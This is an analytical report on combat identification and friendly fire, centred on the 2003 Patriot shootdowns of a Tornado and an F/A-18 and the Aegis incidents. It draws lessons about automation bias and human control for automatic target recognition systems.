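# Combat identification and friendly fire: lessons for autonomous target recognition

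## What combat identification is and how often it has failed

Combat identification is the process of classifying a detected object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown well enough to decide whether to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* requires a picture of the object "sufficient to support an engagement decision". This standard can vary with the situation, so a crew with minutes to spare can ask for more evidence than a crew with seconds.

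Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces by forces that meant to attack an enemy. In November 1758, two British detachments in Pennsylvania, one of them under George Washington, mistook each other for the French in fog and fading light. Between 13 and 40 men died, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. More recently, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a US Central Command statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*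 (2026). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) puts the war's friendly-fire total at four fighters.

Software has done part of the work of combat identification for decades. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies possible targets from sensor data. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system that can run most of an engagement by computer, in January 1984. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the source for that date, is a memoir and analysis by an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

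### From radar contact to impact

The Patriot system uses one radar set to detect, classify, identify and track a contact and to guide the missile fired at it, according to the U.S. Army air defence manual *FM 44-100-2*. A fault in that radar can therefore affect every step.

The radar detects an echo when it stands out from the background strongly enough for the computer to register it. The radar may miss a real object or register interference as one. The software then joins successive echoes into a track, which records the position, speed and assigned identity of what the software treats as a single object. It can merge two aircraft into one track, split one aircraft into two, or build a track out of noise. Tracks from different sensors also have to be matched. According to CNA (2018), a research centre that analyses operations for the US Navy, this step failed before one of the two Patriot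 shootdowns of allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. An early-warning aircraft was reporting a pair of Navy jets as friendly while Patriot listed the same jets as unknown, and the two sets of tracks had never been linked.

Classification is deciding what kind of object the track is. For a ground target, the Office of Technology Assessment describes a series of increasingly specific questions: whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, and then who made it. For an air defence crew, the main question is whether the object is an aircraft or a missile, because crews tend to infer its identity from the answer. An aircraft could belong to anyone, but few crews will suppose that a missile coming towards them is friendly. Patriot classified the British Tornado it shot down in 2003 as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar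 emissions), and the rules then in force let the crew fire at it in self-defence, Hawley writes.

Identification means determining whose side an object is on. The U.S. Air Force divides the wider job into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what its operator intends to do. A crew that recognizes the type correctly can still mistake the side, which is easy to do when both sides fly the same aircraft.

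A person or machine must then decide whether to fire. Even a confirmed enemy may be out of range or less pressing than another target. The decision is harder when a track is still "unknown" as time runs out. It then depends on the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, and on whose authority, a force may fire. The same radar picture could lead one force to fire and another to hold fire, depending on what each assumes about unknown aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two such defaults. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, so in wartime its defenders assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise. NATO's planned air defence of Europe had several layers, and an intruder that slipped past one would meet the next, so its crews would have assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until positive evidence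 marked it as an enemy.

Operators can still correct a targeting error after launch, but new errors can also occur. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, according to Hawley, if they notice the error in time. A missile that finds its own target, however, may home in on one that nobody chose. In 1991 an American radar-homing missile lost the Iraqi radar it was aimed at and locked on to a nearby American one, wounding two soldiers.

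### Where an identity comes from

Evidence of an object's identity comes from its reply when queried, its observable features, and whether it is moving where and how friendly forces have agreed to move.

IFF (identification friend or foe) identifies friendly aircraft by radio. The system sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies if it holds the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, since it may be neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. IFF alone can therefore only classify aircraft as friendly or unknown.

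Forces can identify an enemy by features they observe, such as an aircraft's engines, weapons and radar frequencies. This was simplest in the Cold War, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact each used their own equipment. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that in the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought on the coalition side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France.

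The remaining evidence comes from procedure. Air commanders publish an airspace order that sets minimum-risk routes for friendly aircraft and defines fighter and missile engagement zones. An aircraft that keeps to its route is presumed friendly. This presumption is reliable only if aircraft navigate accurately and everyone has the correct version of the plan.

Two of these sources conflicted in a near miss in 1991. A group of American tanks had radio confirmation that all of a neighbouring unit was behind it. Two Iraqi tanks crossed its front and it destroyed them. Minutes later two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way, and everything about their position suggested they were Iraqi. A gunner saw on his thermal imager that they had the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles and called out to hold fire. They were the neighbouring unit's scouts, well ahead of their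 reported position and driving west, although their unit had reported going north.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when something friendly, civilian or nonexistent is labeled a hostile target, and a false negative occurs when a real hostile target is not labeled as one. Friendly-fire statistics include only false positives against friendly forces. False negatives are counted, if at all, among losses to enemy action. After the 1991 war, some critics alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and then shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department was unsure but thought a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet.

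Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and on civilian airliners need different remedies. A friendly aircraft can carry the right code, and its own side can know its route, but a civilian airliner has no military code and its pilots may not know that anyone is trying to question them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines three airliners shot down by mistake: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

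Firing at a target that never existed is a separate problem. A transponder can't prevent it, because the error occurs earlier, in detection or tracking, but it can still kill people. By Hawley's account, a Patriot system launched in 2003 at a false ballistic missile track caused by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F-18 instead of a missile.

### Patriot's two control modes

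A person *in the loop* must approve each engagement, while a person *on the loop* supervises a system that fires unless they stop it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode puts the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

A Patriot manual from the U.S. Army (2016) lists separate modes for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore approve every launch by hand while relying on identities assigned by the computer. Anyone told that a weapon keeps a human in the loop should ask whether that human decides what the target is or only whether to shoot at it.

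One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where that logic was "brittle" and could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off. In 1991 crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds, because engaging a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step.

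### Friendly fire in past wars

For decades the standard figure for friendly fire was 2 percent of casualties. *Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992), a paper by an Army doctor, traces it to a French hospital survey of 1915, which found that French guns had caused 2.2 percent of artillery wounds. After the war, General Alexander Percin used that number to estimate 75,000 French casualties from friendly fire, and warned that it was "certainly far below reality". An American infantry casebook repeated the estimate without the warning. In 1982 Charles Shrader, an Army historian, estimated "something less than 2 percent" from a collection of recorded incidents, but he later retracted the figure.

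Casualty surveys, in which investigators try to establish what caused every wound in a defined stretch of fighting, are much better evidence. Sa'adah recalculated the figures from the American surveys using one narrow definition of friendly fire, which requires that the shooter intended to hit the enemy. His figures appear in every row of the table except the last.

| Fighting | Casualties counted | Friendly fire, share of deaths | Friendly fire, share of all casualties | Basis |
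|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% | A battalion surgeon's diary and interviews |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% | Interviews, X-rays, recovered fragments, some autopsies |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 10% (from 500 autopsies) | 11% | Wounds from four weapon types the enemy was very unlikely to hold |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% | Official investigations of incidents |
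| Iraq, major combat, 2003 | 109 | – | 17% | CNA's count, 19 of 109 |

CNA calls the 109 in the 2003 row "casualties", but that total is so low for an invasion of this size that it probably covers only deaths. If so, it should be compared with the 1991 figure for deaths, 24 percent, and the two wars are less alike than the matching 17 percent figures suggest.

Counts disagree partly because they define friendly fire differently. James Hopkins, the surgeon on New Georgia and in Burma, originally attributed 16 percent of deaths and 19 percent of wounds to friendly fire, but he had included weapon-cleaning accidents and a soldier who shot himself when his trigger caught on a twig. More of the disagreement comes from what investigators could prove. The Vietnam figures are a minimum because they leave out the 1,406 casualties caused by grenades and mortars, for which the published data do not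 separate American weapons from the enemy's. Sa'adah argues that the 1991 figures are also a minimum, because investigators looked into suspicious incidents and did not trace the source of every wound.

Counts of friendly fire are higher when there is physical evidence of who fired. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour assigned to another American ship. In the 1991 Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted uranium, which leaves a detectable residue on what it hits, and the residue revealed more friendly fire than anyone had suspected. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that friendly fire may normally cause 15 to 20 percent of casualties in war. That seems a fair reading of the surveys, though they cover only a handful of campaigns, mostly in jungle.

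Misidentification causes only some friendly fire. In an Army review of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, it was the main cause in 26 percent, while coordination failures were the main cause in 45 percent. Coordination failures also lead to misidentification, as when a unit is in the wrong place or nobody has told it about its neighbours. A better recogniser would have prevented some of those incidents too, but we cannot assume it would have prevented all of them.

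Misidentification accounts for a higher share of civilian casualties. CNA found that it lay behind about half of those that US forces caused in Afghanistan, as distinct from collateral damage, in which a weapon hits a valid target and also hurts people nearby. In Kunar Province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post watched four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a position from which the soldiers had been attacked before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one and wounded four. The soldiers had time to watch, but both the visible features and the context misled them.

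### Why a share of casualties is not an error rate

Friendly fire is usually measured as a share of a force's casualties from friendly and enemy fire combined, so the figure changes whenever enemy fire causes more or fewer casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and enemy fire killed 111, which puts the friendly fire share at 24 percent. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths from the same mistakes would have been 3 percent. The share can also change with the kind of war. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2011) puts friendly fire at about 1 percent of US Army combat deaths since September 2001, a period that includes the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though StrategyPage is a military news site and its figure is weaker evidence than a survey.

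Some officers preferred to divide friendly fire deaths by the damage done to the enemy. Thirty-five deaths against 20,000 or more Iraqi dead gives a rate well under 1 percent. Sa'adah objected that nobody can fully count that damage, and called such proposals "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports".

*F* also does not measure the number of errors. A mistaken engagement on 26 February 1991 hit two tanks and hurt nobody, while another the next day killed six soldiers and wounded 25. Aircrew who eject and survive are not counted among the dead. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that a pilot shot down by Kuwaiti friendly fire in 2026 was flying over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet.

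A designer of recognition software needs the false-positive rate, which is the number of non-hostile objects labelled hostile divided by all the non-hostile objects judged. Wartime records rarely give the denominator, because casualty reports seldom include the friendly aircraft that a crew correctly left alone. Training grounds come closer to providing it. At the Army's National Training Center in California, for example, lasers and sensors record who shot whom. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that friendly direct fire caused at least 1 percent of the visiting side's vehicle losses there, a low share partly because the resident opposing force destroyed so many of the visitors' vehicles. Of the artillery missions, 3.6 percent hit friendly forces, but only about a third hit anything, so friendly forces were hit in about one in ten of those that did.

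The Patriot figure for 2003 has the same ambiguity. Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 engagements, so 18 percent of engagements were fratricides. That rate leaves out every coalition aircraft that crossed Patriot's coverage unharmed, so the error rate per friendly aircraft must have been far lower. A system can have a high rate of wrong engagements and a low error rate per friendly aircraft when most of what it tracks is friendly.

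## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allied nations deployed another 22, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Their task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They engaged nine, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They had no air defence role, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

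In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, believing they were firing at missiles. Their orders were to fire at ballistic missiles, and their rules also let them fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. One battery shot down a British Tornado that its computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. No Iraqi aircraft were flying, so a crew that recognised a track as an aircraft could have assumed it was friendly.

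### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's IFF query received no reply, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly at about 18,000 feet. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

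Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was likely to use. The software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that the object was a missile rather than an aircraft.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for flying home without a working transponder, but they would follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery might also have queried the aircraft for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded that code. The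 board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

The battery was also without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

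Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board put it at about one minute, and believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the first classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. A crew with a minute could have been trained to hold fire and look again, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject what was on the screen.

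The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the launch. There was a human in the loop who could have stopped the error but had no good reason to suspect one.

Early press reports put some of the blame on the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a claim that the Tornado had re-entered Kuwait outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. But the British board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights. The fault was in the route, because the planners had not accounted for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries.

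### The F-16

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 that was flying to a mission near Baghdad and was about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody (Dewitte, 2003, *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*).

The battery may have been unattended. Government Executive reported, without giving a source, that the crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, and that the radar then misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, this was the only one of the three incidents in which no human was in or on the loop.

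The pilot also made an identification error, mistaking an American radar for an Iraqi one. The Air Force insisted that he did not know what he was shooting at. Other pilots were less apologetic, according to an article on the clash in Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," one F-16 pilot said. Another said of the damaged radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Patriot radars had regularly locked on to friendly jets, and pilots had responded by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling radar aircraft to get the lock broken.

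False alarms did harm even when they did not end in a launch, because pilots learned from them to treat a friendly radar as a threat. One of those pilots then fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, the same type of weapon that another battery had mistaken the Tornado for.

### The launcher safeguard and the F/A-18

After a Patriot unit shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, tracking and selecting targets, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

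On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened on the ground, drawing on a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. With each report the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

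The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified a track as a valid target. Once a launcher was ready, the system would fire without further instruction. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

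Two missiles were launched at Lieutenant Nathan White's jet. According to his father, quoted in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they hit in less than ten seconds. White was killed, and his wingman returned to the ship.

It is unclear whether anyone meant to fire. The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. In Central Command's narrower wording, quoted by NBC News, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two interceptors were launched, and soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's version, in which the order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. But Central Command's summary also says that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that Central Command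 thought the centre intended to shoot. Hawley's account is the only one that explains how the launch came about, and he discussed the case with the officer who led the Army's inquiry.

The safeguard added a pause before firing, but the command that ended the pause also let the system fire automatically. Readying a launcher is normally a preparation, and a careful commander might order it early to leave more time for the decision to fire. With launchers on standby and the computer on automatic, it became the last human step before firing, and whoever gave the order had to remember a mode setting on equipment somewhere else. A real second look would have needed a separate command to fire, which semi-automatic mode provides.

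### How an aircraft can produce a missile track

Central Command's summary did not explain how an aircraft came to look like a much faster missile. The most likely cause is interference between Patriot radars. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains how this could happen. Postol had earlier challenged the Army's claims about Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War.

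A radar measures distance by timing how long its own pulse takes to return. Suppose two similar radars, A and B, are following the same aircraft. A pulse from B bounces off the aircraft and reaches A slightly later than A's own echo. Radar A treats this echo as a late return of its own pulse, and so registers another object farther away along the same line.

The extra distance is (*c* × *dt* + *dR*) / 2, where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the time between the two radars' pulses, and *dR* is the difference between the lengths of their paths. The sum is halved because the radar calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled out and back. If *dR* is ignored, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond puts the ghost 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because the radar points upwards, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. For certain aircraft heights and distances between radars,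 the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol called this a guess, but Hawley later wrote that electromagnetic interference had caused the false track. The number of Patriot batteries made interference more likely. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

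If Postol is right, the two batteries' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the people in the command centre. Two radars that follow the same aircraft can each create a ghost for the other, so a second report would not have been an independent check. A designer who plans to confirm targets by comparing sensors has to ask whether one cause could produce errors in all of them.

The ghost explanation also calls for a different remedy. Better aircraft recognition might have saved the F/A-18 if the software had mistaken the plane itself for a missile. But if the software had tracked an object that was not there, engineers needed to stop the radars from interfering with each other or program the software to reject the false track. Postol also faulted the interceptors, which he thought should have searched only a small area around the predicted target. Instead, they changed course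 substantially to reach an aircraft on a very different path.

### Four accounts of the cause

The official accounts differ mainly in how far back they go. Central Command's account of the Tornado shootdown covers little before the flight itself. A failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also blamed the transponder, but as one of eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and the air defence system as a whole, while Hawley went back to design decisions made in the 1970s.

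| Account | Where it places the cause | What it concludes about the crews |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in the American Forces Press Service report (Tornado only) | The Tornado's transponder | Followed the rules and were not negligent |
| Ministry of Defence (Tornado only) | Classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, IFF procedures, the transponder, routing, and instructions to aircrew | Followed the rules; fully trained, but not to spot false alarms |
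| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, little sharing of tracks between systems, and an operating approach too automatic for the conditions | Trained to trust the software |
| Hawley | Decisions about automation, testing, training and staffing over 25 years | Did what they had been trained to do |

These explanations of what happened are compatible. The British board agreed with Central Command that a transponder reply would have prevented the engagement. Tighter criteria would also have prevented it, and a delay in firing probably would have too. The accounts differ on which of these failures somebody should have expected and fixed.

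Transponder failure is not a convincing full explanation for the shootdowns, because the Army knew that IFF was unreliable. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted mode had repeatedly performed poorly in exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. A 2003 Army briefing obtained by Government Executive warned that the share of aircraft positively identified in exercises and tests in the region "remains too low". With some 41,000 coalition sorties in the war, a few silent transponders were to be expected, and a battery that would fire on any aircraft with a dead transponder and a steep enough descent would eventually encounter one. A working transponder also could not have removed a ghost track.

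The second shortfall the Board identified, the lack of a shared air picture, applied well beyond Patriot. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and software to exchange and match their tracks routinely, though commanders tended to assume they did so. A battery could be "very much alone". A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told MIT Technology Review that two of the three main shortfalls, identification and situational awareness, went beyond Patriot. He did not mention the third, which concerned Patriot's own software, displays and way of operating.

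The Board and Hawley agree on the third shortfall but differ on how easily it can be corrected. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley recommended much the same in 2004, but by 2017 he had come to think that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably was in many respects unreasonable. The Tornado shootdown supports his doubt, because the operator already had to approve the launch, and adding approvals helps only if the person giving them can tell when the computer is wrong.

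### Hawley's causal chain

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached a point where friendly-fire shootdowns were almost inevitable. He did not want the engagements analysed again. Hawley's team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley's 2007 report sets out the chain of causes they identified.

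The problem began with the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which it inherited from Safeguard and which was close to all-or-nothing. Once a crew switched it on, they had few chances to influence an engagement. The designers left operators the tasks that the software could not handle, but paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train people for them.

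Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later upgrades, and operator training and tactical procedures did not account for it. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but its testers never checked whether they could. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile, either because nobody had told them otherwise or because any warnings had little effect.

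The 1991 Gulf War strengthened that belief. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode, but no shootdowns, and the Army was impressed with Patriot's record against Iraqi Scuds. But a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriots had downed no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review. The branch still taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training.

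Training consisted largely of rote drills. Crews practised air battles the same way they practised setting up the equipment, and evaluators passed them for completing the routine. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The 2003 Army briefing that Government Executive described says that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a U.S. Army information paper, says there was "minimal" general knowledge of the data that crews load at start-up and of how those data affect the way Patriot fights. The criteria by which Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile were also preset in the computer, and a crew that did not understand such settings was poorly prepared to question the classification.

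Staffing was the last contributing factor. After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and its assignment practices put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Hawley concludes that this left the crews of 2003 prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

This case study of two shootdowns cannot show how much each link contributed. Hawley does not compare the two Patriot units responsible with the dozens of others that went through the same war without shooting down friendly aircraft. He also had a personal stake, because he had issued the warning that the Army ignored. But a member of the Army's investigating team told him that his old paper had "predicted everything that happened". The Defense Science Board finished its inquiry in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, and it too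 found that crews were trained to trust the software. The British board found the same. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

### Unforeseeable accident or known fault

Hawley and CNAS both call the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems eventually produce because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and too fast for anyone to intervene. On this reading, Patriot's designers could make accidents rarer but could not eliminate them. CNAS also worries that a fleet of identical autonomous weapons could all make the same mistake at once, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes.

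*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects that only the F/A-18 shootdown fits this description. Ghost tracks were a surprising interaction between radars, but they played no part in the Tornado or F-16 incidents. Operators and pilots already knew about most of Patriot's identification problems. The article instead blames the Pentagon's "waterfall" approach to buying software, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and users cannot seriously test the product until it is too late to change the design. Hawley makes the same complaint, so he is closer to this view than his use of Perrow's term suggests.

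Some in the Army may have seen ghost tracks before the problem killed White. The Army's September 2003 information paper records that Patriot units in different parts of the theatre had experienced "anomalies" and had not shared information about them. These may have included false missile tracks, but the paper does not describe them.

The evidence on the Tornado better supports the known-fault explanation, which is also more useful to anyone buying a recognition system. Buyers can ask for the list of known misclassifications and check that the software developers know about each one and that the training course and rules of engagement account for it. Perrow's argument still applies to any fault not on the list.

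### What changed afterwards

The quickest reform was to take the decision to fire away from the Patriot crews. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controlling authority. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF code, which was more reliable.

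The new rule protected aircraft, but it in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire at it. The loss of missile defense had no visible effect because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

After the shootdowns, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to trigger a cockpit warning if its IFF failed. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the American changes included satellite radios to connect Patriot battalion command posts with the headquarters that held authority to identify and engage targets, and software to classify objects and match tracks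 better.

A larger software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, came with a proposal to change who decides to fire. Until then, two people in a van had run each battery's engagements. The Army tried out a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, in which a bigger team with a wider picture would make the decision, as in the combat information centres of Navy Aegis cruisers. Hawley thought this a significant step if the larger team could decide fast enough. But when the Army tested the upgrade, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

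Ten years later Hawley gave the Army credit for several changes. He thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to question and check the computer's classifications.

Hawley's list of what had not changed is longer. Training was not substantially longer and still fell short of what research suggests for a job this complex. The Army had added most of the new material to existing courses and had not adopted the new training methods that researchers recommended. Routine reassignments still moved operators out of their posts before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The Pentagon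 required "positive human control" over such weapons but had never clearly defined it. Hawley wrote that, in practice, developers and users considered "a warm body" at the console enough to meet the requirement. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its mode setting.

Hawley's 2017 assessment appears to be the latest detailed public account of Patriot's controls and training, so their current state is uncertain. The Army's 2016 manual still listed an automatic engagement mode. The Defense Science Board had expected a successor system to absorb Patriot by about 2015, but Patriot was still in service when Hawley wrote. He saw the same development problems in the programmes meant to follow it.

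Recent incidents do little to settle the matter. Trench Art notes that unconfirmed reports blamed a Ukrainian Patriot battery for the loss of Ukraine's first F-16 in August 2024. Patriots probably did not shoot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. Days later, The War Zone (2026) relayed a report, which it could not confirm, that a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three.

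## The Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

The larger Patriot team that the Army tried after 2003 resembled a Navy cruiser's, but two cruiser crews have also fired on the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the crew of USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

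Both ships used Aegis, which combines the long-range SPY-1 radar with computers that track what the radar detects and control the ship's missiles. In 1988, Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment". His comments accompany the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

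Aegis recorded its tracks and most of its operators' button presses on tape, so Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against the data. The tapes did not capture what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their own displays.

### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, when both sides were attacking merchant ships. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, American captains received revised rules under which they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. They also had orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a warning that a suicide attacker would probably seem to be operating normally, so even an airliner that behaved normally could remain under suspicion.

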